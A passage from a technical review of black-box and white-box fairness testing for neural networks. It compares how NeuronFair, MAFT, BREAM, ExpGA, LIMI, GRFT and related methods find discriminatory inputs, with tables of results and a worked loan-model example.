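| Adult, age | 24,495 | 188,057 | 251,156 | 358,201 |
| German Credit, sex | 4,347 | 57,386 | 64,075 | 68,218 |
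| German Credit, age | 44,800 | 236,551 | 239,107 | 255,971 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 10,138 | 167,361 | 197,341 | 302,821 |
| COMPAS, race | 658 | 12,335 | 13,451 | 11,232 |
| MEPS, sex | 6,132 | 77,794 | 101,132 | 130,898 |

NeuronFair was also faster. On Adult with sex protected, it took 121.56 seconds to find 1,000 discriminatory inputs, compared with 156.38 for EIDIG and 298.46 for ADF. Across the eight cases, it took 79% as long as EIDIG on average.

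COMPAS is the only dataset on which NeuronFair found fewer discriminatory inputs than EIDIG. NeuronFair was ahead in the global phase but fell behind in the local phase, where it found 12 discriminatory inputs per starting point to EIDIG's 18. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the dataset's sparse "one-hot" encoding, with a column for each attribute value, makes the gradients from biased neurons less useful.

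To explain the gains, Zheng and colleagues checked which biased neurons each method's inputs activated on Adult with sex protected. NeuronFair's discriminatory inputs activated all 24, EIDIG's 18 and ADF's 15. This comparison favours NeuronFair, because its search is built around those 24 neurons, which it also selected. EIDIG's and ADF's discriminatory inputs changed the network's decision without activating all 24. In the same experiment, the inputs that turned out not to be discriminatory activated none of them. Such a clean split is surprising, because many failed attempts in a local phase are one small step from a success.

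### Did the activations cause the gain?

An ablation, which removes one component of a method at a time, could show what the activations add, but Zheng and colleagues did not run one that removes them. NeuronFair differs from EIDIG in its objective, but also in its step rule, its random neurons, its local probabilities and possibly its number of rounds. Zheng and colleagues credit momentum for part of the improvement, but EIDIG already used a stronger form of momentum in its global phase.

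On Adult with sex protected, NeuronFair's global phase found 864 discriminatory inputs in 1,000 attempts and EIDIG's found 404. For the local phase, both methods started from the same discriminatory inputs and generated 1,000 neighbours of each. NeuronFair found 143 discriminatory inputs per starting point and EIDIG found 142. The twofold gain therefore came from the global phase, which gave NeuronFair twice as many starting points for its local search. The overall success rates were almost the same, at 28% and 27%. The activations guide both phases, so if they carried much information that the output gradient lacks, the local phase should have improved too. Over all eight cases it improved by 2.9%, which suggests that they carry little such information.

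NeuronFair's global phase may have had more rounds in which to succeed. NeuronFair allows 40 rounds per seed, while EIDIG normally allows ten. Zheng and colleagues say that they applied their settings, including the 40 rounds, to every method, but also that they ran the older methods with the best settings from the original papers. If EIDIG stopped after ten rounds, the extra rounds alone could explain the gap. EIDIG failed on 59.6% of its attempts. If each further block of ten rounds failed on the same share of the remaining attempts, 0.596⁴ or 12.6% of attempts would still fail after 40 rounds, leaving 874 successes. NeuronFair had 864. The assumption is generous to EIDIG, because a search that is stuck after ten rounds may well stay stuck, but the calculation shows how much the limit could matter.

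### Later comparisons

In 2025, Quan, Li and colleagues retested the same methods in *Dissecting Global Search* with a limit of ten global rounds, and NeuronFair's lead in the global phase almost disappeared. In that phase, NeuronFair found an average of 441 discriminatory inputs over five datasets, and EIDIG found 434. On the census data, NeuronFair found 521 and EIDIG found 526.

On unrepaired models, NeuronFair found an average of 138,038 discriminatory inputs over both phases, ADF 140,958 and EIDIG 145,420. EIDIG beat NeuronFair in 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and protected attributes. On the census data with sex protected, EIDIG found 57,130, nearly the same count that Zheng and colleagues reported, but NeuronFair found 22,366, down from the 122,370 they reported. On German Credit with sex protected, NeuronFair led with 136,119 to EIDIG's 31,285. Results for a single network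 can evidently differ by a factor of four in either direction, so a lead on one or two datasets is weak evidence that a method is better.

NeuronFair was also slower this time. It took 33,528 seconds on average to finish its search on an unrepaired model, against 11,457 for EIDIG.

Quan and colleagues then came closer to an ablation by combining phases from different methods on the census data. When they ran each method's local phase after the same global phase, NeuronFair's found 19,738 discriminatory inputs in 2,497 seconds, and EIDIG's found 23,039 in 706 seconds. When they followed each method's global phase with the same random local search, NeuronFair's led to 1,944 discriminatory inputs and EIDIG's to 2,340. Neither NeuronFair phase did better than the EIDIG phase it was meant to improve on, although the phases differ in more than their use of activations.

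An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, gave several methods 15 minutes each on 21 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. ADF found more discriminatory inputs than NeuronFair for 12 combinations and fewer for seven, and the rounded counts were equal for the other two. NeuronFair therefore had no consistent advantage in a fixed time, even over the older of the two gradient methods.

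The best evidence that hidden-layer activations help comes from models that discriminate very little. Quan and colleagues retrained networks on extra copies of the training records with the protected attributes flipped, and NeuronFair then found 2,011 discriminatory inputs on average against EIDIG's 840. Perhaps hidden-layer activations still change with the protected attribute when the outputs barely do. But most of the difference comes from German Credit (8,307 against 2,980), and NeuronFair found fewer than EIDIG on models repaired by some other methods.

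### Activations as a gauge of discrimination

The area that NeuronFair uses to choose a layer can also serve as a quick measure of how much a network discriminates. Zheng and colleagues computed it for six versions of a network, the original and five retrained ones, and also estimated the share of discriminatory inputs by random sampling. The two measures ranked the six versions in the same order for all five combinations of dataset and protected attribute they tried. Computing the area takes only one pass over existing records and their copies, with no search.

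The area is less useful for comparing different networks. The original Adult network had an area of 0.75 for sex, and 2.9% of its sampled inputs were discriminatory. The German Credit network had a smaller area, 0.63, but a higher share, 5.2%. A developer could use the area to follow one network through a series of repairs, but not to decide which of two networks is fairer. It's also unclear whether tracking repairs requires access to the hidden layers, because Zheng and colleagues did not compare the area with the average change in output probability, which a black-box tester could measure on the same pairs.

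### DICE tests neurons by switching them on and off

A neuron that responds to the protected attribute doesn't necessarily cause discrimination. Zheng and colleagues infer that the biased neurons do, because discrimination falls when they set those neurons to zero. But setting most of a layer to zero can also eliminate discriminatory inputs by stopping the network from telling applicants apart, for example if it then rejects everyone.

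Monjezi and colleagues built a more careful test into their tool, DICE. The test starts from a finer measure of discrimination than whether the label changes. DICE runs the model on all variants of an input and groups their scores so that two scores in the same group differ by at most 0.025. If there are k groups, the input's discrimination is log₂ k bits. For example, the loan applicant with a = 2 and b = 0 has a 27% probability of approval when s is 0 and 40% when s is 1. These scores fall into two groups, so the discrimination is 1 bit, even though the model refuses both variants and the applicant is therefore not a discriminatory input.

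A second version of the measure, based on Shannon entropy, also considers the sizes of the groups:

log₂ m − Σ (nᵢ/m) log₂ nᵢ

where m is the number of variants and nᵢ is the size of group i. Suppose an applicant has 16 variants. If their scores form four groups of four, both versions give 2 bits. If they form five groups of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, the count of groups gives 2.3 bits and the entropy version gives 1.9, so the two versions disagree about which applicant's case is worse. DICE mainly uses the count. Its purpose is to help developers decide which cases to look at first, since a search can return hundreds of thousands of them. In an hour on the census data, DICE generated 230,593 test cases, of which about six reached the highest level of discrimination found.

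DICE searches without reading activations. Its global phase uses gradients to try to split the largest group of scores, and its local phase uses a general-purpose optimiser guided by the distance between groups. Yet in the 15-minute runs it found 79,000 discriminatory inputs on the census data with sex protected, while NeuronFair found 21,600. Monjezi and colleagues attribute this to smoother feedback, because a score can show progress before any label changes. But Quan and colleagues left DICE out of their main comparison because it took more than four times as long to find only slightly more discriminatory inputs.

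Only the diagnosis uses the hidden layers, and it has two steps:

1. For each layer, measure how far apart the layer's outputs are for variants of the same input. Pick the layer where this distance rises most, in relative terms, above the largest distance in any earlier layer.
2. For each neuron in that layer, force its activation to a positive value and then to about zero, using only values that keep accuracy within five percentage points of the original. Compare the average number of score groups in the two cases.

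The second layer stood out in seven of ten networks. In the census network, switching off one neuron reduced the average number of groups from 22.7 to 18.2 and accuracy from 88% to 85%. Switching on a different neuron reduced the average to 18.7. The largest effect was in a network that predicts students' results, where switching on one neuron reduced the average from 6.4 to 2.3 and accuracy from 100% to 98%. The smallest was in a network that predicts heart disease, where the best single neuron reduced the average only from 6.9 to 6.6.

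This is better causal evidence than a large activation difference, because DICE changes the neuron and measures the effect. It also shows that some neurons reduce discrimination when active, which cannot be seen in a ranking by absolute differences. But Monjezi and colleagues report the number of score groups, so we don't know how many decisions these changes would have corrected.

### From diagnosis to repair

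*RUNNER* (Li, Cao et al., 2024) makes a related distinction between "unfair" neurons, which react differently to different groups, and "responsible" ones, which affect the prediction. It addresses group fairness and starts from the gap between two groups' average outputs. To estimate how much the gap depends on a neuron, it multiplies the neuron's weights by the gap's gradient with respect to those weights and squares the result. This approximates the effect of removing each neuron without removing them one by one.

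On Adult, activations differed between the sexes by an average of 0.076 in the top-ranked fifth of neurons and 0.070 in the next fifth. Discrimination was thus spread over much of the network, which is consistent with 24 of the 32 neurons being biased. In a face-image network, it was mostly in the top fifth. RUNNER retrains the network with a penalty on the differences in the chosen neurons. On Adult, applying the penalty to the top 5% of neurons in each layer reduced the gap between the sexes in favourable predictions from 17 percentage points to 5.3, and applying it to the top 50% reduced the gap to 2.3.

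More recent work edits weights directly. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) first locates the weights that contribute most to differences between groups, then adjusts them. An ablation showed that considering fairness mattered in both steps. *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks* (Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues) applies a similar idea to individual fairness by repeatedly searching for highly sensitive neurons and adjusting their weights.

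For discriminatory inputs, Quan and colleagues provide a direct comparison of repairs. Faire, one of the methods they tested, identifies neurons tied to the protected attribute and adds a layer that dampens them while strengthening others. It then trains only the added layers. CARE looks for the neurons that cause the misbehaviour and searches for better values for their parameters. Quan and colleagues searched the repaired models with GRFT, their own black-box method, which found the most discriminatory inputs on the unrepaired ones:

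| Model | Discriminatory inputs found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 305,820 | 80.4% |
| Repaired with Faire | 278,344 | 77.5% |
| Repaired with CARE | 196,784 | 79.5% |
| Retrained with flipped copies | 7,217 | 79.1% |

These are averages over five datasets, and Faire's results varied widely between them. On German Credit, the number of discriminatory inputs fell from 367,765 to 26,902, but on a set of law-school records it rose from 545,584 to 909,300. Two members of the team had helped create Faire, so they had little reason to make it look bad. Retraining with flipped copies, which removed about 98% of the discriminatory inputs, requires the training data but no information about which neurons are biased.

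## Can gradients be estimated from output probabilities?

In later comparisons, hidden-layer activations added little to the gradient of the output. A tester who can't see inside a network can estimate that gradient by changing one feature at a time and recording how far the output probability moves. MAFT, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, does this and finds about as many discriminatory inputs as EIDIG, the white-box search it copies. It needs extra queries to estimate the gradient, and these are nearly free on the tester's own machine but can be expensive on a remote service.

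### One formula replaces backpropagation

MAFT keeps EIDIG's two phases, its momentum and its reuse of old gradients in the local phase. The only change is the source of the gradient. For each feature i, MAFT computes

(f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h

where f is the output probability, h is a step size, and eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. In other words, it raises feature i by h, leaves the rest of the input alone, and divides the change in probability by h.

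The loan model gives the applicant with a = 2, b = 0 and s = 0 a 26.9% probability of approval. With h = 1, the estimates are:

| Feature | Probability after raising it by 1 | Estimated gradient | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 45.0% | 0.181 | 0.157 |
| b | 18.2% | −0.087 | −0.098 |

The estimates are off by 15% and 12%, but their signs are right. The signs are also right for the variant with s = 1, where the estimates are 0.197 and −0.112. MAFT therefore takes the same step that ADF took with true gradients and reaches the discriminatory applicant at a = 3, b = 0.

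Errors matter more in the local phase, which uses the gradients' sizes. From the discriminatory applicant at a = 7, b = 6, the only step that works is adding a debt. ADF takes that step 31% of the time, MAFT takes it 29% of the time, and a random choice would take it 25% of the time.

### How the error depends on the step

A Taylor expansion shows where the error comes from:

f(x + h·eᵢ) = f(x) + h·∂f/∂xᵢ + (h²/2)·∂²f/∂xᵢ² + …

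Subtracting f(x) and dividing by h gives

estimate = ∂f/∂xᵢ + (h/2)·∂²f/∂xᵢ² + …

The error is therefore of order h, so halving a small h roughly halves the error. It also depends on the second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope changes. For a in the loan example, the second derivative is 0.058, so the formula gives an error of about 0.029 when h is 1. The actual error is 0.024, and it falls to 0.003 when h is 0.1.

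A very small h causes a different problem. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) explains that as h shrinks, the error from the formula shrinks too, but rounding error grows and eventually exceeds it. Neural networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.000004 apart near 40. Adding 0.000001 to a 40-hour working week therefore changes nothing, and the estimated gradient is zero.

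Wang and colleagues tried values of h from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10 in a small trial with 100 seeds and 100 neighbours for each discriminatory input found. MAFT did much worse than ADF when h was 10⁻⁶ or smaller. The results did not differ significantly when h was between about 10⁻⁵ and 10, although the success rate dropped at 10.

They recommend h = 1 because their preprocessing encodes every attribute as an integer, so 1 is the smallest valid change. With h = 1, the estimate is exactly how much the probability changes when the search raises an attribute by one unit. The true gradient describes an infinitesimal change, which the search never makes. The estimate can still be misleading, because the search may lower the attribute instead or change several attributes at once.

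A large step also works better when outputs are coarse. If the lender's service in the loan example rounds probabilities to whole percentages, h = 1 still gives estimates of 0.18 and −0.09, but with h = 0.01 the rounded probability stays at 27% and both estimates are zero. A large step helps in the same way with models such as random forests, whose output changes in jumps. Their true gradient is zero almost everywhere, but a step of h = 1 may cross a jump.

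MAFT's printed procedure raises every feature without checking its permitted range, so a yes/no attribute coded as 1 becomes 2. A network on the tester's machine will accept that, but an online application form may not. The tester could avoid this by lowering such attributes instead.

The idea came from adversarial attacks on image classifiers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used a symmetric version of the formula:

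(f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

The errors of order h cancel, which leaves an error of order h². For the loan applicant, this version gives 0.154 and −0.098, much closer to the true values. But it needs two queries per feature, while MAFT's version needs one per feature plus one for the unchanged input. Chen and colleagues also pointed out that some attacks need only the gradient's sign, so rough estimates are often good enough. MAFT's global phase also needs only the sign.

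### Two calls, but n + 1 queries

The simple version of MAFT sends the model one input per call, so an input with n features takes n + 1 calls. The batched version makes n copies of the input, raises a different feature in each, and sends them all in one call. It uses a second call for the unchanged input, so it needs two calls however many features there are.

The number of queries is still n + 1, because the model has to evaluate every row. MEPS has 137 features, so one estimated gradient takes 138 queries. MAFT needs gradients for both x and its variant x′, so it uses 276 queries.

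Backpropagation takes one forward and one backward pass per input. Baydin and colleagues report that this kind of calculation typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function once, regardless of the number of input variables. In their timings on a formula from physics, estimating the gradient from differences between outputs took 6.9 times as long as evaluating the formula with eight variables, and 28.6 times as long with 50. The equivalent of backpropagation took about twice as long as evaluating the formula in both cases.

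Wang and colleagues argue that MAFT needs about as much computation as EIDIG, because each makes two passes through the network. This counts a call as one pass however many rows it processes. On MEPS, MAFT does roughly 50 times as much arithmetic per gradient as EIDIG. But a graphics card processes the rows in parallel, and the networks are so small that the fixed overhead of each call probably takes up much of the time. In their timings, 1,000 gradients took less than 10 seconds with ADF, EIDIG or batched MAFT, and MAFT was only slightly slower than EIDIG.

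The extra queries therefore hardly matter to a tester who runs the model on a local graphics card. That tester can often use backpropagation instead of estimating gradients, unless the model comes as a compiled program or has no useful gradients.

The extra queries needed to estimate gradients matter a great deal on a paid or rate-limited interface. Suppose a tester searches for neighbours of one discriminatory input on MEPS, with sex as the protected attribute. Like EIDIG, MAFT needs about 400 gradients to generate 1,000 neighbours. Estimating them takes 55,200 queries, while the discrimination checks take only 2,000. At a tenth of a cent per query, the tester would pay $57, including $55 for gradients. A full run can repeat this search for up to 1,000 discriminatory inputs. On census data with 12 features, gradients would still account for 5,200 of 7,200 queries.

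The tester could also use some of these queries to check for discrimination. With h = 1 and a binary protected attribute, the queries for x and x′ include both variants of every applicant one step up from x. At a = 2, b = 0, for example, MAFT has already queried a = 3, b = 0 with s = 0 and with s = 1. The probabilities are 45% and 60%, so it has found a discriminatory input before taking a step. The printed procedure uses these outputs only to estimate gradients, but comparing them would give one discrimination check for each non-protected feature without extra queries.

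For large inputs, the number of queries becomes impractical even on a local machine. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so Chen and colleagues calculate that one full gradient takes 536,406 evaluations with their symmetric formula. ZOO avoids this by estimating the gradient for a batch of 128 values at a time.

### MAFT's results

Wang and colleagues tested MAFT on 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute from seven tabular datasets. They used the same six-layer, fully connected networks that were used for EIDIG. Each method had the usual two-phase budget, with fewer seeds on the smallest datasets. SG was too slow for this experiment, so its figures come from the small trial with 100 seeds.

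| MAFT compared with | Discriminatory inputs found | Number found per second |
|---|---|---|
| EIDIG (white-box) | 5.58% more | 15.91% lower |
| ADF (white-box) | 7.92% more | 70.77% higher |
| AEQUITAS (black-box) | 1,369.42% more | 28.41% lower |
| SG (black-box, small trial) | 292.15% more | 3,158.43% higher |

MAFT and EIDIG did not differ significantly in speed or in the number of discriminatory inputs they found. This is weak evidence that they are equally fast, since results vary widely between datasets and a test on 14 cases could easily miss a 16% difference. MAFT is probably a little slower, because it was also slightly slower when Wang and colleagues timed the gradient calculations alone. The evidence that MAFT finds as many discriminatory inputs as EIDIG is stronger, because it found 5.58% more on average. Poor configuration of EIDIG probably doesn't explain this result, since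 EIDIG's first author helped refine the experiments.

They also compared the estimated gradients with the true ones using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same. For most of the 14 cases, the average was above 0.8, and most individual values were close to 1. For the loan applicant above, the similarity is 0.99.

Cosine similarity can be high even when features with small gradients have the wrong sign, and the global phase gives every sign equal weight. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the directions the two methods would take in the first global round, and the probabilities with which they would pick attributes in the local phase. Both were about as similar across the two methods as the gradients were.

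### The two headline figures have different baselines

The abstract of the MAFT paper reports that MAFT is about 14.69 times as effective and 32.58 times as efficient as existing black-box methods. The effectiveness figure comes from the comparison with AEQUITAS, in which MAFT found 1,369.42% more discriminatory inputs, or 14.69 times as many. The efficiency figure comes from the comparison with SG, in which MAFT was 3,158.43% faster, or 32.58 times as fast.

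MAFT found 3.9 times as many discriminatory inputs as SG, but it was slower than AEQUITAS. A tester who needed a modest number of discriminatory inputs quickly might have done better with AEQUITAS, although its speed varied a lot between datasets. AEQUITAS might not stay as fast in a longer search because, as Wang and colleagues explain, it tends to repeat paths it has already searched.

### BREAM gets its gradients from a copy of the model

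A tester can also train a copy of the model and run backpropagation on that. Jiang, Shen and colleagues built a tool called BREAM around this idea in *Black-Box Fairness Testing with Shadow Models* (2023). They had in mind online services that charge for queries or limit their number. BREAM needs only labels, the list of protected attributes and the permitted range of each attribute. It works as follows:

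1. Draw 500 random inputs, ask the target model for their labels, and train a small "shadow" network on them.
2. Move each input a little in the direction given by the shadow's gradients, ask for the labels of the new inputs, and retrain. Do this twice.
3. Run a two-phase search like ADF's, with gradients from the shadow. Run every discrimination check on the target.
4. When the number of labelled inputs has doubled, sort them into clusters and train a separate shadow on each. Search more in clusters with a higher share of discriminatory inputs. Repeat at each further doubling, with more clusters.

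If each retraining round doubles the training set, the first shadow takes about 2,000 queries to train. Later shadows need no extra queries because they are trained on labels from the discrimination checks. Once a shadow is trained, its gradients can be computed without querying the target, whereas MAFT needs n + 1 queries per gradient. An inaccurate shadow can waste queries by misdirecting the search, but it can't produce a false discriminatory input, because every check is run on the target.

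The clusters help because discriminatory inputs are unevenly spread. When Jiang and colleagues divided random census inputs into four clusters, with race as the protected attribute, 9.4% of inputs were discriminatory in one cluster and 0.3% in another. In most cases, BREAM found more discriminatory inputs with several shadow models than with a single retrained one, but German Credit with age as the protected attribute was an exception.

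They gave each method 50,000 queries, and counted the distinct discriminatory inputs found:

| Dataset and protected attribute | SG | AEQUITAS | ADF (white-box) | BREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 642 | 932 | 8,637 | 8,022 |
| Census, age | 199 | 672 | 8,860 | 9,589 |
| Census, sex | 70 | 1,362 | 16,576 | 17,357 |
| Census, race | 148 | 1,307 | 11,345 | 11,981 |
| Credit, age | 577 | 1,609 | 8,984 | 8,024 |
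| Credit, sex | 369 | 1,304 | 16,653 | 15,531 |

On average, BREAM found 99% as many discriminatory inputs as ADF, even though ADF used the target's true gradients and started from real training records. Jiang and colleagues report that BREAM found 9.3 times as many as AEQUITAS, but the ratios in the table average 10.3, so 9.3 is apparently the average increase, not the average ratio.

The comparison with SG is less informative. SG normally samples 2,000 points to build each decision tree, so 50,000 queries would allow at most 25 trees. To stay within that limit, Jiang and colleagues cut the sample to twice the number of features, or 26 points for the census data. Trees built from so few points are probably much less accurate.

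BREAM saves queries but needs more computation. It took 79% more time than ADF per discriminatory input, partly because it has to train the shadows. The shadow's design made little difference, as the number of discriminatory inputs found varied by at most 9% across three different small networks. But the shadows and the targets were all fully connected networks, so the experiment doesn't show how well a shadow would approximate a very different kind of model.

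Neither team compared MAFT with BREAM. On images, Chen and colleagues found that estimating gradients directly worked much better than attacking a copy of the model, because an input that fools the copy may not fool the target. This matters less for fairness testers, who use the copy only for guidance. BREAM looks like the better choice when queries are tightly limited, because on the census data MAFT would use more than two-thirds of its local queries to estimate gradients.

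Later work still uses approximate models and query limits. *Approximation guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2024) presents AFT, a black-box method that fits decision trees to the model and generates test inputs by sampling paths through them. AFT was 3.42 times as efficient as ExpGA, an earlier black-box method. *Cobweb* (Guo, Zhao and Song, 2025) compares black-box searches under fixed query budgets. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a related method for auditing language models with a limited number of queries, but it estimates differences between groups and does not look for discriminatory inputs.

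### When the service returns only labels

MAFT's formula fails when a service returns only "approved" or "refused". If approval is coded as 1 and refusal as 0, the difference is zero unless the step crosses the decision boundary and changes the label.

At a = 2, b = 0, raising a by one leaves the applicant with s = 0 refused, so the estimate for a is 0. The same step gets the variant with s = 1 approved, so the estimate there is 1. MAFT changes an attribute only if the two signs agree, so it doesn't change a. Raising b changes neither label, so b stays the same too. The search stays at this point for all ten rounds, although it has already queried both variants of the discriminatory applicant at a = 3, b = 0.

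A larger step can help. With h = 2, both variants cross the boundary when a rises, so the signs agree and MAFT moves to a = 3. But an input far from the boundary would need a much larger step, and the result would be little help in choosing small changes. Labels are more useful in the local phase, where every starting point is close to the boundary.

Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the probabilities with a vector that has 1 for the predicted label and 0 for the others. They call this simple but coarse, and leave better solutions to future work. The formula can then be computed, but this approach has the problem described above. GRFT, the black-box method of Quan and colleagues, would also have nothing to guide its search, because it ranks inputs by how much the output probabilities differ between variants. With labels alone, that difference is zero until the search finds a discriminatory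 input.

A shadow model avoids the problem because it learns from many labels at once. If approvals become more common as a rises, a shadow of the loan model will learn a probability that increases with a, even where no single step changes the label. Its gradients then point towards the boundary. BREAM produced all its results in the table from labels alone, so a tester without probabilities can still come close to a white-box search, at least on small tabular networks.

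The main obstacle may be that some services have defences against training a copy from a model's answers, since attackers steal models this way. Jiang and colleagues warn that such defences could make BREAM less effective, and they did not test it against any.

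## Can a search without gradients find more than one with them?

MAFT estimates the gradient, and BREAM takes one from a copy of the model. Three other black-box methods use no gradients. ExpGA (2022) and GRFT (2025) use genetic algorithms, and LIMI (2023) uses a generative network. Each method's paper reports that it found more discriminatory inputs than the white-box methods it was compared with, by factors of roughly 2.5 to 18. Gradients still help in the local phase. In one of GRFT's experiments, a gradient-guided local search found 76% more discriminatory inputs than a random one in the same number of steps, but took almost 400 times as long.

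### ExpGA breeds discriminatory inputs

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, favours the better ones, and combines and alters them over many rounds. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* applies this method to fairness testing.

ExpGA first chooses its seeds by running LIME, the explanation tool that SG also uses, on real records and ranking each record's attributes by their influence on the prediction. A record becomes a seed if its protected attribute ranks high enough. The threshold is set so that about a fifth of records qualify. On German Credit it was 14th place out of 20, so LIME rated the protected attribute among the less important ones for most applicants.

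The seeds form the first population, and ExpGA then repeats these steps:

1. Give each member a fitness score. Set its protected attribute to two opposite values and take the absolute difference between the two output probabilities.
2. Draw a new population of the same size, in which a member's chance of selection is proportional to its fitness.
3. Crossover: pick pairs of members and exchange a run of attributes between them.
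4. Mutation: change each non-protected attribute with a probability of 5%.
5. Run the discrimination check on every member and store the new discriminatory inputs.

The loan model shows why this fitness score can replace a gradient. The protected attribute always adds 0.6 to the score z, but its effect on the probability varies. With b = 0, the effect is 5 percentage points at a = 0, 13 at a = 2, and 15 at a = 3, which is a discriminatory input. The curve that converts scores to probabilities is steepest at 50%, so the difference grows as an applicant approaches the decision boundary. Selecting for a large difference therefore moves the population towards the boundary.

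Crossover is less reliable. The applicants at a = 3, b = 0 and a = 7, b = 6 are both discriminatory inputs. If they exchange debts, they become a = 3, b = 6 and a = 7, b = 0, which are both far from the boundary. A high income offsets many debts, so an applicant's distance from the boundary depends on both values together, and crossover can change one without the other.

Once ExpGA had its seeds, the genetic algorithm accounted for most of its success in finding discriminatory inputs. When random exploration replaced the algorithm, the success rate was at most 6%, compared with an average of 49% for the full method, and each discriminatory input took six times as long to find. This experiment kept the seeds the same, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

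In one-hour runs on a neural network, ExpGA found more discriminatory inputs than ADF for all six combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The ratio of ExpGA's count to ADF's ranged from 1.4 for age in the census data to 8 for sex in German Credit.

### LIMI jumps to the boundary in one step

ExpGA and the gradient methods both approach the boundary over several rounds. Xiao and colleagues wanted to reach it in one step and to produce test inputs that resemble real people. Their method, LIMI, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns lists of random numbers, called latent vectors, into artificial records, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these from real ones. After training, the generator can turn almost any latent vector into a plausible record.

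LIMI works as follows:

1. Train the GAN on the tester's data. This took 13 minutes on average.
2. Draw a million latent vectors, generate a record from each, and query the model for its decisions and confidence.
3. Drop the records with low confidence and assemble 50,000 examples of each decision, repeating some if necessary.
4. Fit a flat boundary, wᵀz + b = 0, that separates the two decisions in the latent space. Here z is a latent vector, and w is a vector at right angles to the boundary, scaled to length 1.
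5. Move each latent vector straight onto the boundary: z₀ = z − (wᵀz + b)w.
6. Add a neighbour on each side, z₀ + 0.3w and z₀ − 0.3w.
7. Turn the three vectors into records and run the discrimination check on each in turn, stopping at the first discriminatory input.

Suppose the latent space is two-dimensional, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1. The vector z = (2, 1) gives wᵀz + b = 1, so it lies one unit from the boundary. Subtracting w moves it to (1.4, 0.2), which is on the boundary. The neighbours are (1.58, 0.44) and (1.22, −0.04). LIMI uses the same w for all million vectors, whereas ADF would compute new gradients at every step.

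The real boundary is not flat, and the neighbours are meant to correct for that. Setting the distance to zero instead of 0.3 roughly halved the number of discriminatory inputs found, partly because it meant testing one distinct record per vector instead of three. The fitted boundary also matters. On Adult, Xiao and colleagues found an average of 56,637 discriminatory inputs with it and 8,418 with a randomly placed one.

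They then compared LIMI with six other methods on neural networks, with a limit of one hour and a cap of a million test cases. The two-phase methods kept their usual budgets. These are the averages over seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute:

| Method | Discriminatory inputs found | Found per second |
|---|---|---|
| LIMI | 149,711 | 50 |
| ExpGA | 49,981 | 24 |
| NeuronFair (white-box) | 8,301 | 2 |

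LIMI's speed advantage over ExpGA varied. On Adult with sex protected, LIMI found 42 discriminatory inputs per second and ExpGA found 39. On MEPS, LIMI found 49 per second and ExpGA found 47. ExpGA's runs in these two cases ended after about 17 and 12 minutes, perhaps because they had reached the cap, so its totals were much lower.

Random sampling would have been a useful addition to the table. For the same networks, Xiao and colleagues found that 42% of random inputs were discriminatory on German Credit with age protected, and 8% on MEPS. To match LIMI's speed, a random search would have needed to check only about 170 inputs a second on German Credit and about 630 on MEPS. A graphics card can check a small network much faster than that if the inputs arrive in large batches. This suggests that NeuronFair finds only two per second more because its processing is slow than because discriminatory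 inputs are hard to find. LIMI is still useful because its records resemble real ones more closely than random inputs would.

LIMI queries the model a million times before its first discrimination check, which would cost $1,000 on a service that charges a tenth of a cent per query.

### More starting points beat longer local searches

Most two-phase methods spend nearly all their effort on the local phase. Quan and colleagues asked whether this was sensible before they designed GRFT. They fixed the total number of local steps at 100,000 and varied how many discriminatory inputs the local phase started from:

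| Starting points × local steps each | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1,000 | 17,694 | 15,438 | 13,232 |
| 200 × 500 | 21,623 | 19,332 | 16,223 |
| 400 × 250 | 25,341 | 23,058 | 19,296 |
| 500 × 200 | 27,525 | 24,834 | 20,984 |

With 500 starting points instead of 100, EIDIG found 61% more discriminatory inputs. ADF and NeuronFair gained almost as much.

The counts leave out the computation needed to find the extra starting points, but it is too small to change the result. EIDIG's global phase succeeded on an average of 434 out of 1,000 seeds in the main experiments. At that rate, finding 400 more starting points would require about 920 more seeds. Each seed takes at most ten rounds, so this would add at most about 9,200 rounds to 100,000 local steps.

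In the loan model, for example, only two of the seven discriminatory applicants (a = 7, b = 6 and a = 7, b = 7) are one step apart, so a local search that stays close to the applicant at a = 3, b = 0 will find nothing new, however long it runs. Real networks have larger discriminatory regions, but a long search around one point still revisits inputs it has already found.

Xiao and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2023. When they used LIMI to supply the starting points for other methods' local phases, those methods found about 1.65 times as many discriminatory inputs on average.

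### GRFT spends its effort on the global phase

GRFT, short for Genetic-Random Fairness Testing, combines a genetic global phase with a random local phase. It takes 1,000 seeds from four clusters of real records, as ADF does, and treats each one separately:

1. Make 100 altered copies of the seed by moving randomly chosen non-protected attributes up or down by as much as five units.
2. Run the discrimination check on all 100. If any are discriminatory, store them all and go on to the next seed.
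3. Otherwise, compute each copy's fitness, which is the sum of the differences between its output probabilities and those of its variants.
4. Keep the fittest copy and replace the others with offspring. To choose a parent, draw a few candidates at random from the fittest tenth and take the best of them.
5. Exchange attributes between the parents, mutate the result, and return to step 2, for up to ten rounds.

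In its local phase, GRFT changes one randomly chosen non-protected attribute by one unit. If the result is discriminatory, the next step starts from there. If not, GRFT goes back to the last discriminatory input, which AEQUITAS does not do.

ExpGA crosses unrelated records, so it can combine one applicant's high income with another's few debts. GRFT is less likely to do this because it crosses altered copies of the same record.

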